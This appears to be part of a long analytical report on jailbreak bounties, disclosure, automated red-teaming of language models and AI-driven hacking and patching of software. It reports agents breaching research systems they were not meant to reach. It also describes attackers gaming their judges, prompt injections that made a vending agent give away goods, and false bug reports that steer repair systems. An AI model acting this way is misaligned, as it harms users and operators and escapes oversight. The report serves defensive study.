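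Whether the remedy works depends on who pays for it. Under the Orange Book, the US government's old scheme for rating secure computers, the government evaluated products that it would itself rely on. The European scheme that followed made vendors pay for evaluations, and the international Common Criteria kept that rule. This gave vendors a reason to look for the evaluator who would ask the fewest questions, charge the least or finish soonest. Evaluators needed a licence, and the threat of losing it was supposed to keep them honest. Anderson had been involved in about half a dozen disputed evaluations and found none of them satisfactory. He thought this was probably partly because bad evaluators faced no real penalty.

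AI developers often choose their outside testers, decide what they may attack and control what they may publish, so the same temptation exists. FAR.AI, which Gleave leads, tests models for many developers before release. Gleave and Barton-Cooper report that companies listen to its findings but dispute their severity, set their own timetable for repairs and don't guarantee that they will act. FAR.AI has still published a leaderboard on which two leading companies did badly, so testers who depend on developers don't always stay quiet.

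Government testers, such as those at the UK AI Security Institute, avoid the problem of payment. Beaumont, who directs the Institute, writes that it has tested more than 30 advanced models and found dozens of vulnerabilities in OpenAI's and Anthropic's biology safeguards, including new routes to universal jailbreaks. But the Institute works with developers who agree to cooperate, and a developer that disliked its findings could presumably stop cooperating.

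Anderson also noticed that an official certificate might make a judge less willing to order the release of a product's technical documents, which someone fighting a forged digital signature in court would want. An AI developer sued over harm could point to its outside testing in the same way. The testing would deserve that weight only if the testers had been free to examine what they wanted and to report what they found.

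### When AI writes the reports

Bounties depend on plausible reports taking some work to write, and language models have removed nearly all of that work. According to Clubic, the maintainers of curl, an open-source program for transferring data, ended their bounty in January 2026 because of a growing number of unreliable reports, many written with AI.

Sending a false report costs almost nothing, but the recipient has to check it. Suppose each check takes an engineer an hour and costs $100. If one report in 20 is genuine, the recipient spends $2,000 on checking for each real flaw, on top of the reward. If AI makes false reports five times as common, that rises to $9,600. A small project run by volunteers can't absorb that, even if the number of real flaws reported hasn't changed. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) makes the related point that the size of a bounty is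 not the cost of producing a confirmed finding. It argues that as AI makes possible flaws cheaper to produce, buyers will pay more for proof, depth and usefulness, and it interprets recent changes to Google's rewards in this way.

Companies have begun to make the people who submit reports do more of the checking. Anthropic's software bounty requires a working demonstration of every flaw, and the company may close theoretical or mistaken reports that an AI wrote. OpenAI pays a 15% bonus for a high-quality report, which rewards the same kind of evidence, though the company has not presented the bonus as a response to AI-written reports.

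A refundable deposit would be more direct. If a programme pays $5,000 for a real flaw and someone sends in reports that each have a 1% chance of being real, each report is worth $50 on average. A deposit of $51, which the sender loses if the report is false, makes sending them unprofitable. A careful researcher who is right 80% of the time would forfeit about $10 per report on average. But any such charge discourages beginners and people in poorer countries, who may bring fresh approaches that a developer's own team lacks.

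A universal jailbreak for biology is harder to check than most software flaws because an expert has to judge whether the answers are detailed and correct. Limiting the programme to accepted applicants keeps the number of reports manageable, but it also makes an unclaimed reward weaker evidence that the safeguards work.

### How to report a jailbreak safely

Someone outside a private programme who finds a dangerous jailbreak may have nowhere to report it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote in August 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a definite way to report one. Google offers a thumbs-down button and a form for legal complaints, neither of which has room to explain the method. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, gives an email address. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent that address a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step instructions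 for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

Researchers who join Anthropic's private programme sign an NDA that forbids them to disclose any jailbreak without the company's consent, even one it has fixed. OpenAI's NDA covers every prompt, answer and finding. It isn't clear whether participants may warn another company if a jailbreak also works on its model. Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's first bug bounty, asked why anyone would sign an NDA "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them". Some researchers instead publish their jailbreaks on social media, where attackers can copy them before the developer fixes the flaw.

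Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026) explains that from January 2027, Anthropic will publish serious flaws it finds in other companies' software 30 days after reporting them, instead of 90, and less serious ones after 45. It may wait longer if there is a compelling security reason. Anthropic shortened the deadlines because when one AI model finds a flaw, someone using another model is increasingly likely to find it too. If the chance of rediscovery is 1% a day, there is a 60% chance that someone else will find the flaw within 90 days, but only a 26% chance within 30.

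The same argument applies to jailbreaks, but less neatly. A close variation may still work after a fix, so publishing the full text could help attackers long afterwards. This is a good reason to keep the prompts and harmful answers secret, but not to permanently hide that a jailbreak existed or how long the fix took.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave draw roughly the same line. They want NDAs to cover full prompts and harmful outputs but let researchers describe their work in general terms once a fix is in place or a deadline has passed. Researchers should also be free to tell governments and other affected developers. Developers should publish their criteria for a serious jailbreak, ideally with an independent expert to hear appeals, and accept reports on every kind of severe harm all year. They should also regularly share jailbreaks and fixes with one another, which the Frontier Model Forum already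 has an agreement to support.

For the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse. It would check who is submitting a report, grade the jailbreak against a common standard, and notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at once. After a limited time for fixes, it would help the researcher publish, pay a bounty from a fund that the developers support, and release figures on how many jailbreaks it had received and how long each company took to fix them. The CERT Coordination Center has done something similar for computer security since 1988, passing reports of software flaws to the affected companies and coordinating their publication. An open-source tool called FLARE-AI, which researchers from MIT, Stanford and other universities released in July 2026, already sends reports of AI flaws into that process, though developers don't have to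 respond.

A clearinghouse would partly answer Anderson's complaint, because no single developer could choose the grader or suppress the result. But developers would still provide the money and could jointly threaten to withdraw it. The clearinghouse would also hold working jailbreaks for several companies' models, which attackers would want to steal, and it too would receive worthless AI-written reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave both look for jailbreaks and would benefit from better treatment of people who do. Even so, their simplest proposals, a published standard and a channel that stays open all year, would cost a developer little, and Anthropic's channel for hacking jailbreaks already doesn't require an NDA.

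## Red-teaming done by AI

Few people can break a well-guarded model, and they charge by the hour, so developers increasingly use other models to do it. An early example was OpenAI's automated attacker, which got a browser agent to send a resignation letter in late 2025. By the summer of 2026, a university group could train such an attacker for about $150.

Automated red-teaming runs in a loop. An attacking model gets a goal, such as making an agent leak a file, and writes a test. The target responds, and a judge scores the response. The judge is usually another language model but sometimes an ordinary program. The attacking model uses the score to write the next test. The loop ends when the judge reports a success or the budget runs out.

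Feedback makes each query more useful. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) compared two attackers with the same number of queries. The one that saw each result before trying again succeeded more often than the one that made independent attempts, especially when both had many queries. Developers can also use the scores from an attacker's attempts to train it through reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward.

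### GPT-Red and GPT-5.6

GPT-Red is OpenAI's internal model for finding prompt injections. According to OpenAI's public account, *GPT-Red* (July 15, 2026), training the model took as much computation as some of the company's largest post-training runs, which shape the behaviour of a model that has already learned from text.

GPT-Red trained against a group of defending models. In each round, a defending model got a task, and GPT-Red controlled something a real attacker might, such as the body of one email. GPT-Red could try several versions of an attack before submitting one. It earned a reward if the defending model did what the attacker wanted, and the defending model earned one for resisting and finishing its task. Both sides then trained on the results, so whenever the defenders learned to resist an attack, GPT-Red had to find another.

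OpenAI tested GPT-Red against GPT-5.1 on scenarios from the 464-participant Gray Swan contest. GPT-Red found a working attack in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for humans. This gap probably exaggerates the difference in skill. Wallace and colleagues found that GPT-5.5, without GPT-Red's special training, roughly matched the humans with a single attack and did much better once it could query the target. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) also warns that contest averages combine the results of experts and beginners, and that human attempts cost far more than automated ones.

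GPT-Red also successfully attacked a deployed AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The clearest gains were against direct injections, in which a user's own message tries to override the developer's instructions. On OpenAI's hardest direct-injection benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol failed one-sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier. It failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. An early version of GPT-Red had discovered a family of attacks that worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1, but they now worked less than 10% of the time. OpenAI found no loss of general ability and no increase in refusals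 of legitimate requests.

The results were weaker for injections planted in web pages, files and emails. Wallace and colleagues kept the stronger half of GPT-Red's attacks, some whole datasets and all coding tasks out of training. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the attacks in these sets. Some of the failures were grading errors, and the researchers had chosen some attacks for their strength, so an ordinary attacker would succeed less often. In the contest's scenarios, fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's attempts against GPT-5.6 succeeded.

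### What automated attacks cost

OpenAI has not published the cost of GPT-Red. For GPT-5.6, it also ran an automated search for universal jailbreaks, which it says took more than 700,000 Nvidia A100-equivalent GPU hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that would cost more than $1.4 million.

Academic systems cost far less. *AgenticRed* (Yuan, Nöther and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 to design whole attack programs instead of single prompts. In each of ten generations, GPT-5 wrote three programs, tried each on 16 harmful requests and kept the best for fuller testing. A run took five days and cost $500 to $1,000, nearly all of it for three GPUs and only about $10 for queries to GPT-5.

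The resulting programs succeeded on 96% to 100% of a benchmark's harmful requests against three small open-weight models. Without changes, the best one succeeded on 100% of requests against GPT-5.1, 88% against GPT-5.2 and 48% against Claude Haiku 4.5.

PIMiner, a system for prompt injection, keeps written notes on what has worked and uses them against new targets. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Agent Against Agent* that training it cost about $147, including $115 for the attacking model. Someone who already subscribes to Anthropic's coding agent would pay only about $20 extra, for queries to the targets. On one benchmark of just 21 tests, with up to ten tries per test, PIMiner succeeded in 13 tests (61.9%) against GPT-5.1 but only one (4.8%) against Claude Opus 4.5.

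The UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (February 2026) reports that an automated attack found universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's classifiers and GPT-5's input filter. The attack cost about $330 and used about 660,000 queries against the classifiers, and cost about $210 and used about 800,000 queries against the filter. It took months to develop and ran on accounts exempt from bans.

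Such figures cover computing time and queries, and would fit within the $1,000 budget of the weakest attackers on RAND's scale. They leave out the expertise needed to build the system and the consequences of being detected. If each failed query carries a 5% chance of losing an account, as assumed earlier, an outsider who made 100,000 failed queries would lose about 5,000 accounts.

### Fixed tests and adaptive tests

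A fixed test runs a stored list of attacks. In an adaptive test, the attacker changes the attack after seeing how the defence responds. *The Attacker Moves Second* found that defences tested only on fixed attacks fail against adaptive ones.

A developer that trains its model on the attacks in a fixed test, or on similar ones, can pass the test without making the model much safer. GPT-5.6 resisted every human-written attack in the contest's dataset, apart from one that turned out to be a grading mistake. But people wrote those attacks for older models and didn't revise them for GPT-5.6. GPT-Red did adapt its attacks, so its success rate of under 4% is better evidence of how well GPT-5.6 resists attack. Other attackers might still succeed more often, because GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks and could be weaker against different methods.

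An attacker who can't invent new attacks still gains by choosing among known ones based on what has worked before. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) studied how to pick the next attack from a library of 30 published jailbreak methods, with five tries for each harmful request. Against GPT-5.2, trying the methods in random order succeeded on 19% of requests, while starting with the methods that had worked best in the past succeeded on 77%.

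When the researchers added a filter, the old ranking became unreliable. The method that had ranked first dropped out of the top ten, and following the old order succeeded on only 19% of requests, down from 77%. An attacker that updated its ranking after each request, and asked a language model which methods suited the next one, succeeded on 34.6%. Most of the fall therefore came from the filter, but nearly 16 percentage points came from using old information. A red team that kept the old order would have underestimated the attacks' potential success rate by at least that much.

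A developer can make attackers relearn what works by changing its filters often, but they may relearn it quickly. In a test without a filter, an attacker that started with no past results and only counted each method's successes and failures as it went reached a 64% success rate against GPT-5.2. Keeping test results secret therefore gives a developer limited protection against anyone who can make enough attempts.

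### Where the loop breaks down

Everything in the loop depends on the judge. Yuan and colleagues asked five people to check 200 of their judge's decisions. The judge had counted 151 attempts as successes, and a majority of the five agreed on 138 of them, or 91%. But the majority considered 52 of the 200 attempts failures, and the judge had counted 13 of those, or a quarter, as successes.

That error rate matters little when most attacks work, but it makes the judge nearly useless against a well-guarded model. If only 1% of attempts succeed and the judge counts a quarter of the failures as successes, about 4% of the successes it reports are real. FAR.AI's graders miscounted only 2.3% of failures, yet at the same 1% success rate three-quarters of their reported successes would still be false. Developers therefore need more human checking as their models become harder to break.

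An attacker trained on a judge's scores also learns to exploit the judge's mistakes. Wallace and colleagues found that their attackers often used ambiguous rules to get harmless answers marked as violations. The team gives no reward for attacks that break the rules of the test, and rejects jailbreaks that already contain the forbidden material and only ask the model to rework it. The problem also affects theoretical results. *Chasing Moving Targets* (2025) has one model play both attacker and defender, and its proof that the defender ends up safe assumes that the judge can recognise harm.

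Automated attackers can also become repetitive. In early experiments with only one defending model, the attackers in OpenAI's project often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Adding defenders with different strengths helped, because no single attack worked on all of them. AgenticRed's programs used one technique in all ten generations and another in eight, probably because GPT-5 drew on the same published research each time.

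Majumdar and Chavan's argument that repeated testing eventually closes every hole depends on each round having some chance of finding each attack. If the attacking model keeps repeating similar attacks and never tries a certain family, the chance of finding attacks in that family is zero, and those holes stay open however many tests the developer runs.

Developers also can't tell what to repair just from seeing an attack succeed. *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026) points out that when a judge assesses only the outcome, the defender learns that an agent failed but not what made the failure possible. If an agent leaks a file, the cause could be the model, a permission or a tool. OpenAI's procedure for reported jailbreaks is to reproduce each one, reduce the risk and test again. When the company published the vending machine results, it was still testing new safeguards for that system.

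If an automated system confirms 1,000 separate flaws a month and engineers can fix 100, the backlog grows by 900 a month. The developer then has a long list of working attacks on its own product, which would be valuable to anyone who stole it.

### If both sides become equally fast

Suppose automation speeds up attackers and defenders by the same factor, k. In Anderson's example, the software has a million equally rare bugs. Paddy, the attacker, finds about one a year, while Brian, the defender, finds about 1% of them. If both work k times as fast, Paddy finds about k bugs in a year, and the chance that Brian has missed any particular one is exp(−0.01k). If Brian repairs each bug as soon as he finds it, and the repairs last, the number of working bugs Paddy has after a year is about

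k × exp(−0.01k)

The table compares this with a case in which the pool refills, so that a new bug appears for every one Brian repairs.

| Speed-up for both sides | Bugs Paddy finds in a year | Still working, if the pool empties | Still working, if the pool refills |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| 100 | 100 | 37 | 63 |
| 500 | 500 | 3 | 99 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.05 | 100 |

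When the pool of bugs empties, automation helps Paddy at first, because he finds more bugs and Brian still misses most of them. Past a 100-fold speed-up, Brian removes bugs so quickly that few of Paddy's still work at the end of the year. But Brian is better off than he was without automation only when the speed-up reaches nearly 650-fold.

Speeding up both sides equally is like letting the original contest run for longer. A year at 100 times the speed is like a century at the old pace. At a speed-up of 1,000, Paddy still peaks at 37 working bugs, but he gets there in about five weeks. The speed-up doesn't change the size of this peak, which is the number of bugs times Paddy's hours divided by Brian's, divided by e (about 2.718). To lower the peak, Brian has to start with fewer bugs, work more hours relative to Paddy, or close several bugs with each repair.

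Brian's later advantage disappears if the pool refills as fast as he empties it. This could happen if AI also speeds up the release of new models, tools and features. Paddy's working bugs would then level off at about 100, and more speed would only get him there sooner. If new bugs instead kept arriving at 10,000 a year while testing became 1,000 times as fast, Brian would still win in the long run. Paddy would find about one new bug a year, and each would work for about five weeks on average.

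Unreliable or slow repairs also help Paddy. If one repair in 100 fails unnoticed, then at a speed-up of 1,000 he has about ten working bugs after a year instead of 0.05, and he has more at higher speed-ups. If each repair takes 30 days however fast the testing is, the most working bugs he has at any one time rises from 37 to 84 at a speed-up of 1,000.

These numbers come from a hypothetical program whose bugs are all equally hard to find, so they aren't a forecast for a language model. They do show that a developer needs to know whether the number of remaining flaws is falling. The developer can't tell this from a rise in the number its automated testers find, because at first they would find more whether or not the number remaining was falling.

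### Where the two sides are not equal

The defender has several advantages that the calculation leaves out. GPT-Red could sometimes see everything a defending model did after reading an attack, and could often see the probabilities the model gave to each piece of text. An outsider usually sees much less. The developer can also keep its best attacking model private, as OpenAI does with GPT-Red.

Testing before release becomes far more valuable as testing speeds up. In three months alone with the software, Brian removes 0.25% of the bugs if he tests at the original speed. At 1,000 times that speed, he removes 92%, and Paddy's peak falls from 37 working bugs to three. A developer that shortens its testing period because the tests now run faster gives up much of this benefit.

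Developers can also train models on each attack they find. GPT-5.6 was trained directly on GPT-Red's attacks, and it then blocked many attacks that weren't in its training data. An attacker who finds a jailbreak gets no comparable benefit, although a record of what worked helps in choosing the next attack.

An attacker can use a working attack at once, while the developer has to find the cause, change the model or its safeguards, check that legitimate requests still get through and release an update. Some attackers can also judge their results more easily than others. A thief who tries to make an agent send out a file can see whether it arrives, but a novice seeking help with a weapon may not recognise a wrong answer.

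Attackers can practise on open-weight models and also use them to write attacks. AgenticRed's success against closed models shows that this can work. This is consistent with the finding that few attacks on one generation of Google's Gemma models worked on another, because the Gemma study reused finished prompts, whereas AgenticRed's programs kept searching when they reached a new target. The programs needed 94 queries per success against GPT-5.1 and 736 against Claude Haiku 4.5. If each failure carried a 5% chance of losing an account, an attacker would need about six accounts per success against GPT-5.1 and 38 against Haiku 4.5, so detection would make the attack harder without ruling it out.

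A developer with a closed model, plenty of computing power and fast repairs probably gains more from automation than its attackers do. The developer of an open-weight model gains much less after release, because it can't repair copies already downloaded. In Anderson's example, Brian could no longer remove bugs after release day, and the number of working bugs Paddy has would keep growing by about k a year.

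### What human experts still add

Human testers are still needed despite GPT-Red's victory over the contestants. Wallace and colleagues say in a footnote that people may find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red did not consider. GPT-Red has also had less training on jailbreaks, attacks that use images, and attacks that take several turns of conversation. OpenAI plans to keep using human and outside red teams alongside it.

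Automated systems also need human ideas to get started. Yuan and colleagues gave AgenticRed two attack methods to build on. When they removed the stronger one, the system stopped improving after the second generation, even though it still had the same tools. A practitioner interviewed for *Organization Matters* (2025) similarly said that automated tools have no examples to learn from on new subjects until experts write some.

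This evidence shows that people help to build automated attackers, but not how much they add once one is running. FAR.AI's leaderboard gives some reason to doubt that they add much, since its expert did better mostly by leaving out useless combinations and did not seem to find new kinds of weakness. However, that expert was choosing from a fixed set of known techniques, which left little room to invent new ones.

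A developer could measure what people add by having experts and an automated system test the same model separately and comparing the flaws they find. Suppose the automated system finds 200 separate flaws, the experts find 50, and 40 are on both lists. If the two searches are independent, the system has found about 80% of all the flaws, because it found 40 of the experts' 50. The total would then be about 250, including about 40 that neither side found. If only five flaws are on both lists, the system has found about 10%, and the total is about 2,000. Both searches probably favour the easiest flaws, which would make the overlap too large and the estimated total too low. The developer would also have to count families of attacks rather than individual attacks, because an automated system can produce many variations on one idea.

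## Automated hacking and repair of ordinary software

Faster testing helps a defender only if repairs keep up, and ordinary software gives the best evidence on whether they do. Attackers and defenders have used AI on software for longer than on language models, and with software it is usually easier to tell whether an attack or a repair has worked. AI systems also run on ordinary software. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 also got into OpenAI's own research systems. They chained several weaknesses, including login details leaked online and previously unknown flaws, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026). SecurityWeek links the incident to a flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system.

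### What it costs to break into a hardened network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would get through it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Unlike an earlier, easier simulation, Zero Energy had no route planted by its designers for the attacker to find.

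Each model started with network access but no login details, and had to gain administrative control of the research division's Windows machines. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026), two OpenAI models did so in every completed run, while an older one always failed. The times and costs come from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

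| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. It succeeded in all twelve runs, which gives 95% confidence that its success rate on this network is at least 78%.

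The models had several advantages that a real attacker might not. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. The network had automated protection on its machines but no people or AI systems responding to alarms, and AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored login details. A misconfigured router also let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones. AISI described this as "a position of assumed compromise" (quoted in Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*), so the test shows what these models can do once they are partly inside a network.

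Other features of the test probably make the danger look smaller than it is. AISI thinks better tools, a larger budget or human guidance could improve the results. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) says Zero Energy may be more secure than many real networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. But Haigh says the test provides no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

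Against such a team, the attacker's speed would matter more than the $168. Suppose defenders have a 10% chance each hour of noticing an intruder and throwing it out. An attack that takes 42.6 hours would finish undetected about 1% of the time, one that takes 15.4 hours about 20% of the time, and one as short as the fastest run 57% of the time. If a new model works faster without becoming easier to notice, the same security team will stop fewer attacks.

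The same ability may soon be available without safeguards. In July 2026, AISI found that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones on hacking tasks. An open-weight model as capable as the Astra models could appear in 2027, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*. It might also be cheaper to run. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that one of AISI's earlier hacking tests cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the lower price only helps if the run succeeds.

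Defenders can buy the same kind of search. AISI had models attack its own computing platform, and one found a way for an ordinary user to reach other people's data. The attack chained five steps, and AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. Finding it cost less than £150, and the whole project used less than £1,000 of model time.

### From a suspected flaw to a patch

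A defender who finds a flaw still has to confirm it, write a patch, get the patch into a release and see that people install it. In the 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, automated systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in open-source programs and patched 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 per task. But the competitors didn't have to get maintainers to accept the patches or users such as hospitals to install them.

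OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes how the company used an unreleased model in October 2026 to search Linux for flaws that let an ordinary user of a machine take full control of it. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026), AI agents first picked out the 7% of the code that mattered for security and that such users could reach. Other agents found 2,308 possible flaws in that code within 12 hours. A third group spent 30 hours testing these in isolated machines and triggered 1,724 of them. The agents then built working attacks for 948 distinct flaws and wrote a patch for each.

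The run cost $1,213,430, or about $1,280 for each of the 948 flaws. This includes the attacks, the patches and the leads that came to nothing, but not the researchers' time. Much lower figures usually cover only part of the work. Xint's *The falling cost of a hack* puts the cost of finding one critical web browser flaw at $43 in July and $4 in September, but Xint, which sells tools for finding flaws, already knew the flaw existed. Someone searching unfamiliar code also pays for the searches that find nothing.

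OpenAI's researchers still had to check the agents' work. In an early run, the agents reported 200 successful attacks, but 20 of them had exploited an unknown flaw other than the one the agent was assigned to test. Patching the assigned flaw would not have stopped those attacks. OpenAI added an automatic check for this mistake, and people continued to review every attack, patch and severity rating before anything went to the Linux maintainers.

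Ten days after the run began, Linux's maintainers had patched 61 of the 948 flaws, or about 6%. Another 43 had patches waiting in a staging area, and 299 were under public discussion, where attackers could read about them. At least 545 had reached none of these stages. The agents had found the candidates in only 12 hours, though ten days is a short time for maintainers to deal with hundreds of reports.

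### Where the work piles up

OpenAI and the security company Trail of Bits started Patch the Planet in June 2026 to help open-source projects find and repair flaws. By October 25 the programme had 1,995 findings from 68 projects, according to Exame's *OpenAI acelera busca por falhas, mas correções viram gargalo da defesa* (2026). It had produced patches for 679 of them, and the projects had accepted 466.

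That is about 117 accepted patches a month. At that pace, patching the remaining 1,529 findings would take another 13 months, even if nobody found any more. Thirteen months is about twice as long as AISI estimates open-weight models need to catch up with closed ones, though the pace may improve and some findings may turn out to be harmless.

Maintainers have good reason to be careful. Trail of Bits reviewed more than 130 of the programme's accepted changes and found they had introduced 21 new faults. Sixteen affected how the software worked, one slowed it down and four broke builds or tests. None weakened a security protection. Engineers had already checked these changes, so a maintainer who accepted AI-written patches without review would probably see more faults.

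When one person owns the whole system, repair can be quick. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, used an AI agent to find 13 security problems on a personal website in about 15 minutes, and the agent spent another hour addressing them. Brockman didn't have to find the right engineer, agree on a severity rating or wait for a release date.

OpenAI tries to make repair inside a company more like this with its Defense Factory, a system of AI agents that take each finding through to a checked repair. The table, based on OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing*, summarises the delays the system is meant to remove.

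| Step | Usual delay | What the agents do |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Findings wait for someone to investigate | Start investigating at once |
| Triage | Duplicates hide the urgent findings | Merge duplicates and test which flaws an attacker could use |
| Ownership | Findings wait for an owner | Identify and verify the owner |
| Repair | Engineers repeat the investigation | Give reviewers a tested patch with evidence |
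| Verification | Fixes go unchecked after release | Retest each fix once it is in place |

People still decide whether to accept a patch, including those from Codex Security, OpenAI's code-scanning tool. By June, the tool had automatically marked more than 500,000 findings as fixed, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI wants AI to fix vulnerabilities, not just find them* (2026). Nobody can order a volunteer maintainer to deal with a patch this week, as a company can with its own engineers.

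Majumdar and Chavan's discovery rate counts only flaws that the defender has removed, so it excludes the 1,316 Patch the Planet findings that were still unpatched in October.

An accepted patch protects a machine only once the people who run it install the patch. OpenAI advises treating any well-resourced person with an ordinary account on an out-of-date system as if they had full control of it, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI says its AI pipeline found, patched 948 Linux security flaws*. Haigh wants organisations to address flaws within hours, not days. For the kernel flaw connected with OpenAI's July incident, the US cybersecurity agency CISA recommended patching by August 30, at least a month after the attack.

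### When the attacker writes the bug report

Automating repair gives attackers a new target. A repair system that takes instructions from bug reports is open to prompt injection, because anyone can write a report. *Adversarial Bug Reports as a Security Risk in Language Model-Based Automated Program Repair* (2025) tested this with false reports designed to make an AI system write a harmful patch, and the system did so in 90% of cases. Writing a report cost about $0.0003, while processing it cost about $0.87, or 2,900 times as much.

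At those prices, an attacker who spent $100 on false reports could cost the defender $290,000. A project could limit this cost by capping how many reports it processes, but it would then miss some real ones. Open-source maintainers already have this problem with worthless AI-written bounty submissions, and an automated repair system could turn some of those submissions into dangerous code.

Human review helps less if the attacker can keep trying. Suppose reviewers catch 95% of harmful patches. Each false report then has a 4.5% chance of getting a harmful patch through, and 100 reports, which cost the attacker three cents in total, have a 99% chance of getting at least one through. This assumes that reviewers never become suspicious and that each report succeeds or fails independently, so the real risk is probably lower.

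A better safeguard is to make the system reproduce a flaw before trying to repair it, as OpenAI's agents did with Linux. That would filter out reports of flaws that don't exist, but not reports that describe a real flaw and recommend a harmful repair. The system would therefore also need to choose the repair without relying on the reporter's advice.

### More attacks on old weaknesses

In the autumn of 2026, attackers were mostly using AI to find neglected security holes. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the NCSC had seen a marked rise in such attacks since September. The attackers combined programs originally written for red-teaming with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. One such program, Artex, was reportedly used in a breach of the European Commission.

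These attackers exploited only familiar weaknesses, including leaked or default passwords, badly configured systems and poorly protected connections between programs, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*. The NCSC judged that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen.

Preventable attacks can still become more common, because many organisations neglect basic security. Herley argues that many weaknesses go unused because exploiting them doesn't pay, which helps to explain why these organisations avoided harm for so long. Searching thousands of companies for a forgotten password used to take too much work. An AI agent can keep searching cheaply, and the NCSC says that a key which might once have gone unnoticed for years can now be found in minutes.

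The NCSC's judgement covers only the attacks it knows about. The current programs are noisy and easy to detect, so a quieter attacker with a new method would be less likely to appear in its evidence. The agency warns that future versions may be stealthier. Preventable attacks can also take a lot of work to stop. An organisation has to know about every system it owns before it can protect them all. ITPro's *AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had* points out that some older industrial systems are hard to patch or can't support modern protections.

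Defenders can exploit an attacker's thorough searching. The NCSC recommends planting decoys, such as false login details, where no legitimate user would go. If a network contains one real forgotten key and ten convincing decoys, an agent that tries them in random order will reach the real one first only one time in 11. Otherwise it tries a decoy first, which alerts the defender. Here the attacker has to avoid every mistake, as Gaynor argued, although decoys would not catch an agent that learns to recognise them.

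### A lasting advantage or a long exposure

Optimists argue that defenders are working through a stock of old flaws. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives selected organisations access to its Claude Mythos Preview model to find flaws in important software before attackers do. Anthropic reports that many of the flaws the model found were ten or twenty years old, and that the oldest had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Once everyone has patched such a flaw, attackers can no longer use it. Developers can also run the same models on new code before release, which attackers usually can't do. OpenAI argues that wider access to capable models could therefore shift the economics in defenders' favour.

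However, the stock may be much larger than previously thought. OpenAI found just over two dozen Linux flaws of this kind with its GPT-5.5-Cyber model in June and 948 with a stronger model in October. Software companies and researchers disclosed 10,740 flaws in August 2026, compared with 5,045 in January, according to Google figures reported by The Indian Express. As with automated red-teaming, finding more flaws doesn't show whether fewer remain.

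Amateurs can also use models to find serious flaws. In *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?*, Fernholz describes how Max Justicz, a robotics executive with a hobbyist's interest in security, found a severe flaw affecting Ubuntu servers. Justicz, who had found a bug in the same code years before, asked a model to look for others at least as bad and had an answer in two hours. Justicz reported the flaw and the maintainers patched it, but a criminal with the same access would have kept it secret.

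OpenAI's *defense factory playbook* describes a "defenders' window", the time left to strengthen systems with today's AI before AI-enabled attacks become widespread. David Chismon of the NCSC expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences aren't yet mature enough to rely on. Both views could be right about the next few years, though they may differ about the period after that.

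The outcome will probably differ between kinds of software. A web browser that updates itself can benefit from a patch within days of its release. A controller in a power station may keep the same flaw for a decade, and attackers can learn where to look from every patch published for newer versions. Haigh advises taking systems offline if nobody can patch or monitor them.

### What carries over to language models

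Getting everyone to install the patch is the slowest step in fixing ordinary software, but it is the easiest step for the developer of a closed model. When Anthropic trained a new classifier for Fable 5, it could deploy it to every user at once. It also didn't have to publish the details, whereas an open-source patch shows attackers what was wrong. An open-weight model is more like the controller in the power station, because old copies stay in use.

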